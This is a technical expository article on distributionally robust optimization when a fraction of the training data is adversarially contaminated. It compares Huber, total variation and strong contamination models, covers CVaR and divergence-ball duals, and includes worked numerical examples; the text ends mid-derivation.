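# Distributionally robust training when part of the training data is contaminated

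## The setting: contaminated training data and worst-case risk

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) methods fit a statistical model so that it performs acceptably on every distribution in a chosen set, including the least favourable one. Robust statistics, an older field, seeks estimators that don't depend much on data corrupted by recording errors, false labels or deliberate tampering. Both problems can arise together, when a fraction of the training data may come from an adversary and the model should still do well on the distribution the data would otherwise have had, including the worst-off parts of that distribution. Hashimoto and colleagues asked in 2018 whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Zhai, Dan and colleagues answered in *DORO* (2021) with a modified form of DRO.

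Some vocabulary comes first. A model has parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, and a loss function ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model does on a data point z, which is usually an input together with its correct label. In regression the loss might be the squared difference between the predicted and the true value. The expected risk of θ under a distribution P is the average loss over P:

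R(θ; P) = E_P[ℓ(θ, z)]

The learner wants the θ that makes this smallest. Since nobody knows P, the learner collects N training points and minimises their mean loss instead, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM is the default way to train a model, and it works well when the training points are independent draws from P, there are enough of them, and the model is later used on data from P. Contamination violates the first of these conditions.

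### Three models of contamination

P denotes the clean distribution, which the training data would follow without contamination, and P_train denotes the training distribution, which they actually follow. The contamination fraction ε is the share of the training data that an adversary controls. The adversary is a modelling device and need not represent a real attacker. A guarantee that holds against the worst possible choice of bad points also holds against accidental ones, such as typing errors.

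The statistician Peter Huber introduced the oldest of the models in 1964. Under Huber contamination,

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where R is an arbitrary distribution. Each training point comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from R otherwise. In Huber's own paper, as Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, recount, P was a normal distribution, ε was a known constant, and only R was unknown. There is an equivalent description, which Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, state for finite sets of outcomes: P_train gives every outcome at least 1 − ε times its clean probability. So the adversary can dilute the clean data but cannot remove any particular part of it.

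Total variation contamination drops that restriction. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. The adversary may pick any P_train with TV(P, P_train) ≤ ε. Every Huber mixture satisfies this bound, because its probability for an event A differs from P(A) by ε(R(A) − P(A)), which is at most ε in absolute value. But some distributions that satisfy the bound are not Huber mixtures. For a fair coin and ε = 0.1, Huber contamination can move the probability of heads anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, while TV contamination can move it anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

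The TV adversary can do more than the Huber adversary because it can choose which clean points to take probability from when it adds new ones. This matters a good deal to a learner who cares about small groups. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's patients have a rare disease, and that ε = 0.1. Under Huber contamination, these patients still make up at least 4.5% of the training distribution, although misleading records may now surround theirs. Under TV contamination, the adversary can replace all of them, leaving the learner with no data on how the model treats them.

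Under strong contamination, the adversary corrupts the sample instead of the distribution. N points are drawn independently from P, and the adversary then inspects them and replaces an ε fraction with arbitrary points. Each replacement deletes a clean point, so the adversary can remove rare patients here too. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes two powers that this adversary has and Huber's lacks. It sees the sample before deciding what to corrupt, and it can remove points as well as add them.

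The Huber model is a special case of the TV model, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) describes strong contamination as subsuming the TV model. This is because one can always draw a clean point and a contaminated point jointly so that they differ with probability at most ε. A sample from P_train then looks like a clean sample in which someone replaced about εN points. The match is slightly inexact because strong contamination caps the number of bad points at εN, whereas under Huber contamination the number is εN only on average, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. For N = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the number of bad points under Huber contamination has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 30, so a strong adversary with ε = 0.11 covers practically every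 case.

An adversary who sees the sample before altering it can do more than one who must commit in advance, but *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) shows that this advantage is limited. In the paper's example of the advantage, the data are flips of a fair coin, and the adversary may alter half of them. The adversary turns over the flips of whichever side came up less often, so the learner receives either all heads or all tails, each with probability one half. Independent draws from a single fixed P_train cannot reproduce that pattern. The main theorem applies to any procedure that works against an adversary who must commit in advance. If the learner gathers a polynomially larger sample and runs the procedure on a random subset of it, the procedure works almost as well against an adversary who sees the sample first. The required sample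 size also grows with the logarithm of the number of possible data points, and for some tasks a polynomial increase is unavoidable.

Deleting data also does only limited harm in at least one classical problem, deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, a sample large enough to handle Huber contamination at level 2ε is large enough to handle TV contamination at level ε. This makes the choice between the two contamination models less worrying for that problem, but it gives no bound for a group whose members are missing from the data. They also found that, for some pairs of distributions, a test calibrated to a value of ε only slightly below the true one breaks down completely, with its two error probabilities summing to nearly one as the sample grows.

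Zhai and colleagues model their training data with Huber contamination, and Li and colleagues allow strong contamination. Both require ε < 1/2, because beyond that point the adversary's data could outnumber the clean data and be mistaken for it.

### From the clean distribution to the test distribution

Contamination is one of several reasons why a trained model may disappoint. Li and colleagues, building on Blanchet and colleagues, arrange the reasons along a chain:

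P → P_train → P̂_N → P_test

The first arrow is contamination. The second is sampling, which leaves the learner with only N points. The empirical distribution P̂_N puts weight 1/N on each of them. Under strong contamination, sampling comes first, since the adversary alters the sample itself. The third arrow leads to the test distribution P_test, which describes the data the model is used on after training. The arrows show order in time, so the third does not mean that P_test depends on the contaminated sample. We measure how far P_test departs from the clean distribution P.

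The learner faces three kinds of error. Contamination error is the gap between P and P_train. Collecting more training points doesn't reduce it, because they also come from P_train. Sampling error is the gap between P_train and P̂_N, and it shrinks as N grows. When it is large, the model overfits, doing well on its training points and badly on new ones. Test-time shift is the gap between P and P_test, as when one hospital trains a model on its own patients and another hospital uses it. More data from P doesn't reduce this gap either.

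Blanchet and colleagues distinguish errors that arise before the learner chooses a model from errors that arise afterwards. Contamination happens before training begins, so the learner can try to undo it, but the learner can only prepare for distribution shift, which happens later. This is why the direction in which one takes the worst case matters.

### Worst-case risk over groups that nobody has labelled

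DRO was designed for the later errors. The learner names an ambiguity set U(P), a set of distributions that might turn up at test time, and evaluates θ by the largest expected loss over that set. This is the DRO risk:

R_DRO(θ; P) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] : Q in U(P) }

U(P) is typically a ball around P that contains every distribution Q within some distance or divergence ρ of P. The radius ρ sets the largest shift the learner guards against. When ρ = 0, the ball contains only P, and the DRO risk is the ordinary expected risk.

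In subpopulation shift, a much-studied kind of shift, the test distribution is a part of the clean distribution. The model is tested on only one group, which may be the group on which it performs worst. Suppose the population contains groups D_1, …, D_K, which may overlap, as groups defined by race and groups defined by sex do. Write R_k(θ; P) for the expected loss within group k. The goal is to minimise the largest of these, R_max(θ; P) = max_k R_k(θ; P). The average loss can be low even when R_max is very high, because the loss of a group that makes up 5% of the population has a weight of only 5% in the average.

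If every training point had a group label, one could compute R_max group by group. Such labels are often unavailable. Zhai and colleagues, following Hashimoto's group, give two reasons: group membership may be hard to extract from the input, and all the characteristics that should count may be hard to list in advance. The learner may then know only a lower limit on group size. Let α, the smallest group share, be the probability of the smallest subpopulation on which the model must do well. The natural response is to guard against every possible group whose share is at least α.

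Conditional value at risk, CVaR_a, is the mean loss over the worst share a of a distribution P, so CVaR_0.1 averages the highest tenth of the losses and CVaR_1 is the plain mean. It is also a DRO risk, whose ambiguity set contains every Q that gives no event more than 1/a times its probability under P. Such a Q is always a subpopulation of P in a slightly generalised sense, by an argument that Vallinayagam and colleagues use for an adversary who censors data. If we keep each point z with probability a·q(z)/p(z), where p and q are the probabilities under P and Q and the ratio a·q(z)/p(z) never exceeds one, the remaining points have distribution Q and make up a share a of the population.

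The bound on the worst group follows quickly. Restricting P to a group of share P(D_k) multiplies probabilities inside the group by 1/P(D_k), which is at most 1/α. Every group therefore lies in the ambiguity set of CVaR_α, and

R_max(θ; P) ≤ CVaR_α(θ; P).

Making CVaR_α small also makes the expected loss small on every group of share α or more, including groups nobody has identified. The bound can be loose, because the ambiguity set also contains collections of points that share nothing except a high loss. Suppose half of all points have loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, in the same proportion in every group. Each group then has expected loss 0.5, but CVaR_0.2 equals 1.

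### Where the two aims collide

All of this assumes access to P, but the learner has a sample from P_train. DRO raises the weight of points with high losses because a badly served group would have high losses. Contaminated points often have high losses too, since a false label contradicts the pattern that the model has learned from the clean points. If the contaminated points have the highest losses, then at ε = 0.1 they make up a tenth of the training data but half of the worst fifth, so a learner who minimises CVaR_0.2 gives half of the weight to the adversary's points. ERM also suffers, but less, because it gives them a tenth of the weight. Zhai and colleagues traced DRO's poor and unstable accuracy on real data to this problem. Discarding the points with the highest losses can remove contaminated points, but it can also remove clean members of a badly served group, because both have high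 losses and the loss alone does not distinguish them.

A small example makes the quantities concrete. Fix a model and suppose that its losses on ten training points are

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 8.0,

where the last point is the contaminated one, so that ε = 0.1. The mean of the ten losses is 1.24. Without the contaminated point it is 0.489, so one point in ten has raised the apparent risk to about two and a half times its value on the other nine. The effect on training is just as plain. A change of parameters that lowers the loss of 8.0 by 1, and raises each of the other nine by 0.1, reduces the mean of the ten, and ERM would accept it although the model has become worse on every clean point.

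The learner sees the ten losses but does not know which point is bad. The losses of 0.9 and 1.2 might belong to a small group that the model serves poorly, and DRO is meant to reduce such losses. If the adversary replaced a point instead of adding one, the list is also missing a tenth clean loss. If that loss were 2.0, the mean of the clean sample would be 0.64 rather than 0.489, and the learner could not recover it from the ten remaining numbers.

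## Two opposite worst cases and their closed forms

The phrase "robust to ε-contamination" has two readings, which lead to opposite calculations. In the first, the training data are clean, but an ε share of the data the model is used on after training may be arbitrary. The learner knows the clean distribution and has to work out what its mixture with the arbitrary data, with weights 1 − ε and ε, could be. In the second, the arbitrary share is in the training data, and the model is meant for clean data. The learner then knows the mixture and has to work out what the clean distribution could be. The derivations below ignore sampling error and treat the distribution of the training data as known.

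### Contamination at test time

Suppose that P_train = P and that the model will face a test distribution Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, where R is unknown. The Huber set around P contains every such Q. The expected loss under Q is

E_Q[ℓ] = (1 − ε) E_P[ℓ] + ε E_R[ℓ].

The adversary controls only the second term. E_R[ℓ] cannot exceed the largest loss that any data point can produce, and an R that puts all its mass on a point with nearly that loss comes as close to it as we like. The DRO risk over the Huber set is therefore

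(1 − ε) E_P[ℓ(θ, z)] + ε sup_z ℓ(θ, z).

Over a total variation ball the adversary can also take probability away from P. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, derive the worst case by separating what the adversary deletes from what it adds. If TV(P, Q) = d, with d at most ε, then P and Q have a common part C of mass 1 − d:

P = (1 − d)C + dR₁ and Q = (1 − d)C + dR₂.

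The adversary deletes dR₁ and adds dR₂. The added mass contributes at most d · sup ℓ. By the first equation, C gives no event more than 1/(1 − d) times its probability under P, so C belongs to the ambiguity set of CVaR_{1−d}, and the common part contributes at most (1 − d) CVaR_{1−d}(θ; P). That product is the part of the mean loss that comes from the highest 1 − d share of losses. Raising d exchanges low losses for the supremum, which cannot reduce the total, so the adversary uses its whole budget. The DRO risk over the ball is

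(1 − ε) CVaR_{1−ε}(θ; P) + ε sup_z ℓ(θ, z).

The adversary reaches this value by deleting the ε share of P with the lowest losses and putting the same amount of mass where the loss is highest.

Both formulas contain a supremum, so both need a bounded loss. Squared error is unbounded because a label can lie arbitrarily far from the prediction. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, and it is also unbounded. In linear regression with squared error and unrestricted labels, any ε above zero makes both risks infinite for every θ, so the learner cannot use them to tell a good model from a bad one.

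### Contamination in the training data

Now let P_train = (1 − ε)P + εR, where the learner knows P_train and ε but neither P nor R. A clean distribution P is compatible with the data if some R completes the equation. The compatible distributions are exactly those that satisfy

P(A) ≤ P_train(A)/(1 − ε) for every event A.

The mixture equation implies the inequality P_train(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A), since εR(A) cannot be negative. Conversely, suppose that P satisfies the inequality, and define S(A) = P_train(A) − (1 − ε)P(A). S is never negative, it adds up over disjoint events as a probability does, and its total mass is 1 − (1 − ε) = ε. Dividing S by ε therefore gives a probability distribution R that satisfies the mixture equation.

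The same condition holds for densities. An event with probability zero under P_train must have probability zero under P, so P has a density w relative to P_train. This density is at most 1/(1 − ε) except on an event of probability zero. At ε = 0.1 the cap is 1.11, so a group that makes up 5% of the training distribution could have any share of the clean distribution from zero, if the adversary added all of it, to 5.6%, if the adversary added none of it. On a sample of N points, no point may have a weight above 1/((1 − ε)N).

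The extreme values of the clean risk follow from the cap. For a compatible P, the expected loss equals the mean of wℓ under P_train, where w lies between 0 and 1/(1 − ε) and averages 1. To make this mean large, we set w to its cap on the highest losses, and the weight runs out once we have covered a share 1 − ε. The result is CVaR_{1−ε}. To make it small, we set w to its cap on the lowest losses and to zero on the highest ε share, which gives the trimmed mean. Hence

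trimmed mean ≤ E_P[ℓ(θ, z)] ≤ CVaR_{1−ε}(θ; P_train),

and some compatible distribution attains each end. Zhai and colleagues build on the lower end, which they combine with a divergence ball.

Neither CVaR_{1−ε} nor the trimmed mean needs a bounded loss to be finite. If losses are never negative, CVaR_{1−ε} is at most the mean training loss divided by 1 − ε, so it is finite whenever that mean is. The trimmed mean is finite even when the mean training loss is infinite, because the lowest 1 − ε share of losses lies below a finite threshold.

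If the adversary may also have deleted clean data, P can lie anywhere in the TV ball of radius ε around P_train, because TV distance is symmetric. The largest possible clean risk becomes (1 − ε) CVaR_{1−ε} + ε sup ℓ, as before. The smallest is (1 − ε) times the trimmed mean plus ε times the lowest loss any point can have, by the same argument with the sign of the loss reversed. When that lowest loss is zero for every model, the optimistic learner chooses the same θ under both kinds of contamination.

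### The ten-loss example

This example uses the ten losses from 0.1 to 8.0, with ε = 0.1, and assumes that no point can have a loss above 10. The last column of the table shows the result when the adversary raises the loss of its point from 8.0 to 10.

| Quantity | Closed form | Value | Value if 8.0 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over the Huber set | 0.9 × 1.24 + 0.1 × 10 | 2.116 | 2.296 |
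| Worst case over the TV ball | 0.9 × 1.367 + 0.1 × 10 | 2.23 | 2.43 |
| Largest compatible clean risk (Huber) | mean of the highest nine | 1.367 | 1.589 |
| Smallest compatible clean risk (Huber) | mean of the lowest nine | 0.489 | 0.489 |

The contaminated point contributes 0.72 to the first value, 0.80 to the second, 0.89 to the third and nothing to the fourth. CVaR_0.9 depends on this point most because it drops the harmless loss of 0.1 and spreads the freed weight over the other nine points, including the contaminated one. In the first two rows, another 1.0 comes from an imagined test point with a loss of 10, which the learner adds to the corruption already in the data.

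The third value is a valid upper bound only if the adversary just added points. If it instead replaced a clean point whose loss was 10, the clean mean would be 1.44, which exceeds 1.367. Only the TV formula, which gives 2.23, would still provide an upper bound.

The four quantities can rank models differently only when losses take more than two values. Under the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the supremum is 1 for every model, since a false label can contradict any prediction. If e is the error rate on the training distribution, the four quantities become (1 − ε)e + ε, min(1, e + ε), min(1, e/(1 − ε)) and max(0, e − ε)/(1 − ε). None of them falls as e rises, so the model ERM selects, which has the lowest training error, minimises all four. The choice between them matters for graded losses such as cross-entropy, which also tend to be unbounded.

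### Keeping the supremum finite

According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work on contamination at test time typically assumed a bounded data space or restricted the class of functions. Their method learns a bounded region from the data and lets the adversary place its mass only there. The term "credal set" in their title comes from imprecise probability theory, where it means a closed convex set of distributions that someone considers plausible. The largest expected loss over such a set is a DRO risk.

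The learner first splits the training data in two. It uses one part to fit a score, for example the distance from the sample mean in units of the sample's spread. The points with scores up to t form an ellipsoid that grows with t. The learner uses the other part, with m points, to choose t. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of these m points inside the ellipsoid differs from the ellipsoid's probability under P by at most r = √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) for all t at once. The learner therefore takes the smallest ellipsoid B that holds at least a share 1 − γ + r of the held-out points, which ensures that P(B) ≥ 1 − γ with probability at least 1 − δ.

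The method cannot certify a γ below r. For γ = δ = 0.05, it needs about 740 held-out points, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive for small datasets. With 3,000 held-out points, r is about 0.025, so the ellipsoid must contain 97.5% of them.

The learner then minimises

(1 − ε) E[ℓ(θ, z) | z in B] + ε sup { ℓ(θ, z) : z in B },

where the expectation uses a centre distribution P_c, such as a parametric model fitted to the data or the empirical distribution. The supremum often has a simple form. For an absolute loss |a·z + b|, where a and b depend on θ, and an ellipsoid with centre μ, covariance matrix Σ and radius t, it equals |a·μ + b| + t√(aᵀΣa). The adversary's term thus acts as a penalty on large coefficients, and standard convex solvers can handle it.

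Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the expected test loss that holds for all θ at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound has the form of the objective above with an adjusted ε, plus a term for points outside B. The adjusted ε combines the contamination and the mismatch between P_c and P inside B. The extra term is a moment of the test loss times a power of the probability outside B. With the second moment, γ = 0.05 and a tenth of the test data contaminated, this term is 0.21 times the root-mean-square test loss if all the contamination lies inside B, and 0.38 times if all of it lies outside.

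A learner without test data doesn't know the amount of contamination, its location, or the moment, so Chen and colleagues describe the bound as a structural decomposition. If P is continuous and P_c is the empirical distribution, the mismatch is 1, its maximum, because every training point has positive probability under P_c and zero probability under P. The theorem excludes that case, so one has to treat the empirical average as an estimate of a mean under P.

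Their experiments cover three problems. The first is a stock-ordering task with five products and heavy-tailed demand, in which 0%, 10% or 20% of the test points came from sudden surges. The method gave the best trade-off between the mean and the variance of cost when surges were present. When there were none, a large ε made it too cautious, though at its best setting it roughly matched the best competing method. It took 1.3 seconds in total, compared with 1.7 to 23.5 seconds for the alternatives.

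The second task was to predict house prices in western California from data in the east of the state. The mean absolute error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a DRO method based on Wasserstein distance, $127,000 for ERM and $130,000 for CVaR.

For the third, a classification of online comments, they added the contamination term to GroupDRO, which minimises the largest loss over labelled groups. Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups rose from 45.6% to 51.6%, and mean accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.8%. ERM had a mean accuracy of 89.1% but reached only 2.2% on the worst group. Training ordinary GroupDRO on the points inside B gave 45.3%, so the filtering alone does not explain the gain. All the classifiers were linear models on fixed text features, which makes the objectives easy to compare. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method would work with a large neural network.

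These results concern the first reading. Chen and colleagues assume clean training data in their theory and do not deliberately corrupt the training data in any of the three experiments. They leave to future work a set that models both kinds of contamination, possibly with different fractions.

### Pessimism after the decision, optimism before it

Blanchet and colleagues turn their distinction between errors before and after the choice of a model into a game against nature. In DRO nature moves second, with θ in view, so the learner minimises a maximum. With contaminated training data nature moves first, and the learner then works with a sample that still carries information about P. Blanchet and colleagues argue that this learner can afford to be optimistic, and should minimise over θ and over the possible clean distributions together:

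inf_θ inf { E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] : Q a possible clean distribution }.

Moving second makes this strategy plausible but does not prove that it works, because the learner still does not know which possible clean distribution is the true one. Better support comes from cases where double minimisation yields good estimators, such as an example from Jiang and Xie that Blanchet and colleagues report. It estimates a typical value θ from numbers z₁, …, z_N by minimising the weighted sum of squares Σ ωᵢ(θ − zᵢ)² over θ and over positive weights with Σ 1/ωᵢ = N². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best weights for a given θ reduce the sum to the square of the mean absolute deviation from θ. The sample median, a classical robust estimator, minimises this quantity.

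They also cite a theorem on estimating a mean in d dimensions under TV contamination, for distributions whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With high probability, double minimisation of the squared error gives an estimate within a constant times σ(ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/N)) of the true mean. No estimator can improve on this dependence on ε, d and N. The inner minimum ranges only over "resilient" distributions, whose means barely move when any small share of the distribution is removed, so the theorem supports optimism combined with an assumption about what clean data look like.

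Li and colleagues likewise reserve DRO for errors that arise after the decision, because DRO fixes its ambiguity set without inspecting the training data. For contaminated training data, they call CVaR the opposite of robust estimation, because the compatible distribution that attains it puts weight only on the 1 − ε share of points with the highest losses. They criticize an outlier-robust form of Wasserstein DRO on the same grounds, which approaches a variant of CVaR as its radius shrinks to zero.

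### An upper bound that outliers can steer

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, take the pessimistic approach to contaminated training data. They want an estimate that, for all θ at once, is at least the true clean risk, so that the guarantee also covers the θ the learner chooses. Their adversary may corrupt a share of the points completely and shift all the others slightly. Without the small shifts, their estimate is the TV formula, (1 − ε) CVaR_{1−ε} + ε sup ℓ. They prove that any other estimate with the same guarantee is at least as large everywhere, because every distribution in the ball might be the clean one and a smaller estimate would be too low for at least one of them.

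The guarantee correctly bounds the risk, but a learner also needs to know which θ has the smallest risk. Consider estimating a single number θ with the squared loss (θ − z)². The clean data all lie at 0, so the right answer is θ = 0, but a contaminated tenth of the training distribution lies at 90. ERM returns the mean, 9. Under Huber contamination, the tightest upper bound on the clean risk is CVaR_0.9, which for θ near 0 equals (8θ² + (90 − θ)²)/9. Its minimiser is θ = 10, which is further from the truth than ERM's answer. The bound is valid at θ = 10, where it equals 800 and the clean risk is 100. But at θ = 0, where the clean risk is zero, the bound is 900, so the learner rejects the correct answer. If the adversary moves its point to 900, the bound's minimiser moves to 100. The trimmed mean discards the outlier, so its minimum is at 0 in both cases.

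Bennouna and Van Parys acknowledge that their method gives more influence to points with high losses, contrary to the usual practice in robust statistics. They argue that discarding outliers makes sense only under structural assumptions about the clean distribution, such as normality or bounded variance, which they do not make. The example supports their argument. The point at 90 might be genuine, and the contaminated points might be among the zeros. The clean distribution would then have a ninth of its mass at 90 and a mean of exactly 10, and the pessimistic learner would be right. The optimistic learner would report a risk of zero at θ = 0, where the true risk is 900. It is impossible to tell from P_train alone whether the point at 90 is genuine.

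An assumption about the variance nearly settles it. The distribution with a ninth of its mass at 90 has variance 800. If the learner knows that the clean variance is at most 100, the clean distribution can have at most about 1.25% of its mass at 90, so its mean must lie between 0 and about 1.1. One of the robust mean estimation algorithms that Blanchet and colleagues review imposes both constraints. It caps the weight of each point at 1/((1 − ε)N), as the density condition requires, and accepts only weights that keep the sample's covariance matrix close to the one the clean data should have.

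## The dual of worst-case risk over a divergence ball

We assume for now that the training data are clean and the learner only has to guard against a shift between training and test. The DRO risk over a ball around P is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, so we can't compute it by trying each one. Convex duality turns this maximum into a minimum over one or two numbers. The same calculation gives the weight of each training point in the worst case, which explains why a contaminated point does more damage under DRO than under ERM.

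### Divergence balls

If Q gives no mass to events that have probability zero under P, it has a density ratio w(z) = q(z)/p(z), which is never negative and averages 1 under P. An f-divergence measures how far Q is from P by averaging a convex function of this ratio:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w(z))],

where f(1) = 0 and f(t) is infinite for negative t. By Jensen's inequality the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when Q = P. The ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ.

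The function f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, which is half the expected squared deviation of the density ratio from 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has f(t) = t log t − t + 1. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) omits the factor ½ from chi-square, so the same ball has twice the radius there.

Total variation is also an f-divergence, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, if the definition is extended to distributions with mass outside the support of P. The divergence of such a distribution is finite only if f grows no faster than linearly, as it does for total variation. The chi-square and KL functions grow faster, so their balls contain only reweightings of P. On a sample, the worst case can change the weight of each training point but cannot add new points, so the formulas below do not include the supremum over all possible data points that appears in the TV formula.

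### Deriving the dual

Write ℓ for the loss ℓ(θ, z) at a fixed θ. In terms of density ratios, the DRO risk is the maximum of E_P[wℓ] over all w ≥ 0 with E_P[w] = 1 and E_P[f(w)] ≤ ρ. The objective is linear in w and the constraints are convex. Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the radius and a multiplier ν, of either sign, to the normalisation. The Lagrangian is

E_P[wℓ] + λ(ρ − E_P[f(w)]) + ν(1 − E_P[w]) = λρ + ν + E_P[w(ℓ − ν) − λf(w)].

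For any w that satisfies the constraints, the two added terms are zero or positive, so the Lagrangian is at least E_P[wℓ]. Its maximum over all w ≥ 0 is therefore an upper bound on the DRO risk, whatever λ and ν are. This maximum is easy to find because the constraints that tied the points together have gone, and one can choose w(z) separately at each z. The best value at a point with loss ℓ is λf*((ℓ − ν)/λ), where

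f*(s) = sup { st − f(t) : t ≥ 0 }

is the convex conjugate of f. Choosing λ and ν to make the upper bound as small as possible gives the dual:

R_DRO(θ; P) = inf { λE_P[f*((ℓ − ν)/λ)] + λρ + ν : λ ≥ 0, ν real }.

The argument so far proves only that the left side is at most the right. Equality, known as strong duality, holds if some w satisfies the radius constraint strictly (Slater's condition) and f is finite on both sides of 1. For a discrete reference distribution, *Emissions-Robust Portfolios* (2026) uses w = 1, which has zero divergence and so satisfies the constraint strictly for every ρ > 0. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) state the result for any P and credit it to Alexander Shapiro. They add that finite multipliers attain the minimum whenever the DRO risk is finite.

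If the loss is convex in θ, the dual objective is jointly convex in θ, λ and ν, so the learner can minimise over all three together. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex in θ, but minimising the dual objective over λ and ν still gives the DRO risk at each θ.

### The Cressie–Read family

The Cressie–Read divergences use

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)), with k > 1.

Setting k = 2 gives chi-square, and letting k fall to 1 gives KL. To find the conjugate, set the derivative of st − f_k(t) to zero, which gives t = (1 + (k − 1)s)_+^(1/(k−1)), where the subscript + replaces a negative number by zero. Substituting this back gives

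f_k*(s) = [(1 + (k − 1)s)_+^b − 1]/k, with b = k/(k − 1).

Now insert f_k* into the dual and write η = ν − λ/(k − 1). The objective becomes

((k − 1)^b/k) λ^(1−b) E_P[(ℓ − η)_+^b] + λ(ρ + 1/(k(k − 1))) + η.

As λ grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Solving for the λ that balances them leaves a problem in η alone:

R_DRO(θ; P) = inf over η of { c(ρ) E_P[(ℓ − η)_+^b]^(1/b) + η }, with c(ρ) = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

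The worst-case density ratio is the t that attains the maximum in the conjugate. When the ball is small enough that λ is positive, this ratio is proportional to (ℓ − η)_+^(b−1). Points with losses below the dual variable η therefore get no weight in the worst case, and the exponent b − 1 determines how fast the weight grows above η.

**CVaR.** Take f(t) = 0 for t between 0 and 1/a, and infinity above 1/a. For any radius, the ball is then the ambiguity set of CVaR_a. The conjugate is f*(s) = s_+/a, and the dual becomes

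CVaR_a(θ; P) = inf over η of { E_P[(ℓ − η)_+]/a + η }.

Increasing η by a small amount raises the second term by that amount and lowers the first by P(ℓ > η)/a times as much. The two changes balance when a fraction a of the losses lies above η. So η separates the worst fraction a of the losses from the rest, and every point above it has the same density ratio, 1/a. In the ten-loss example with a = 1/3, the threshold is η = 0.6, and the formula gives 3 × 0.83 + 0.6 = 3.09. The losses 0.9, 1.2 and 8.0 each get 30% of the weight, and the loss at the threshold gets the remaining 10%.

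CVaR corresponds to the limit k → ∞ in the Cressie–Read family, but only if the radius ρ grows with k. If ρ stays fixed, c(ρ) and b both tend to 1, and for a bounded loss the DRO risk tends to the mean loss.

**Chi-square.** Here b = 2 and c(ρ) = √(1 + 2ρ), so the weight grows linearly with ℓ − η. At small radii, η lies below every loss and may be negative, so it excludes no points and only sets how unequal the weights are. On the ten losses at ρ = 0.1, η is −3.85. The contaminated point's loss is 11.85 above η and the smallest loss is 3.95 above it, so the contaminated point gets three times the weight of the point with the smallest loss. As ρ increases, η rises and reaches the smallest loss, 0.1, at about ρ = 1.99. For ρ ≥ 4.5, the ball contains the distribution with all its mass on the contaminated point, and the DRO risk equals that point's loss, 8.0.

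**Kullback–Leibler.** As k falls to 1, η = ν − λ/(k − 1) goes to minus infinity, so the threshold disappears and every point keeps some weight. The conjugate is f*(s) = e^s − 1. Minimising over ν gives ν = λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], and what remains is

inf over λ > 0 of { λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λρ }.

The density ratio is exp((ℓ − ν)/λ), so ν is the loss at which a point keeps its original weight. On the ten losses at ρ = 0.1, λ is about 6.6, ν is about 1.76 and the risk is 2.42. Only the contaminated point gains weight. The KL and Cressie–Read duals both leave a one-dimensional search. As *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2022) describes, the search is over the multiplier λ for KL, because the normalisation has a closed form, and over the threshold for Cressie–Read, because the multiplier has a closed form.

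The exponent b also determines which losses have a finite risk. The Cressie–Read risk is finite if the loss has a finite b-th moment, while the KL risk needs E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] to be finite for some λ, which fails for many heavy-tailed losses. Duchi and Namkoong show that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the excess DRO risk of the model fitted to N points shrinks like N^(−1/2) for k ≥ 2 but only like N^(−1/b) for k < 2. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. At k = 1.5, where b = 3, halving the excess risk takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for k ≥ 2.

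A smaller k gives more protection because the ball is larger at a given radius. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 points with ρ = 0.5 and then rotated the true decision boundary at test time. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest mean loss and k = 1.5 the highest, and under a large rotation the order reversed. A tenth of the labels were wrong in both the training and test data, so the simulation measures robustness to shift, not to contamination.

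### When chi-square risk is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

For chi-square there is a shortcut that needs no minimisation. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive it from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Write u = w − 1 and let μ and Var be the mean and variance of the loss under P. Since u averages zero,

E_P[wℓ] = μ + E_P[u(ℓ − μ)] ≤ μ + √(E_P[u²] · Var) ≤ μ + √(2ρ Var),

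because the radius constraint is E_P[u²] ≤ 2ρ. Equality requires u to be proportional to ℓ − μ and to use the whole radius, which gives

w = 1 + √(2ρ/Var) (ℓ − μ).

This w averages 1 and lies on the boundary of the ball, but it is a density ratio only if it is never negative. The smallest loss ℓ_min gets the smallest weight, so the closed form

R_DRO(θ; P) = μ + √(2ρ Var)

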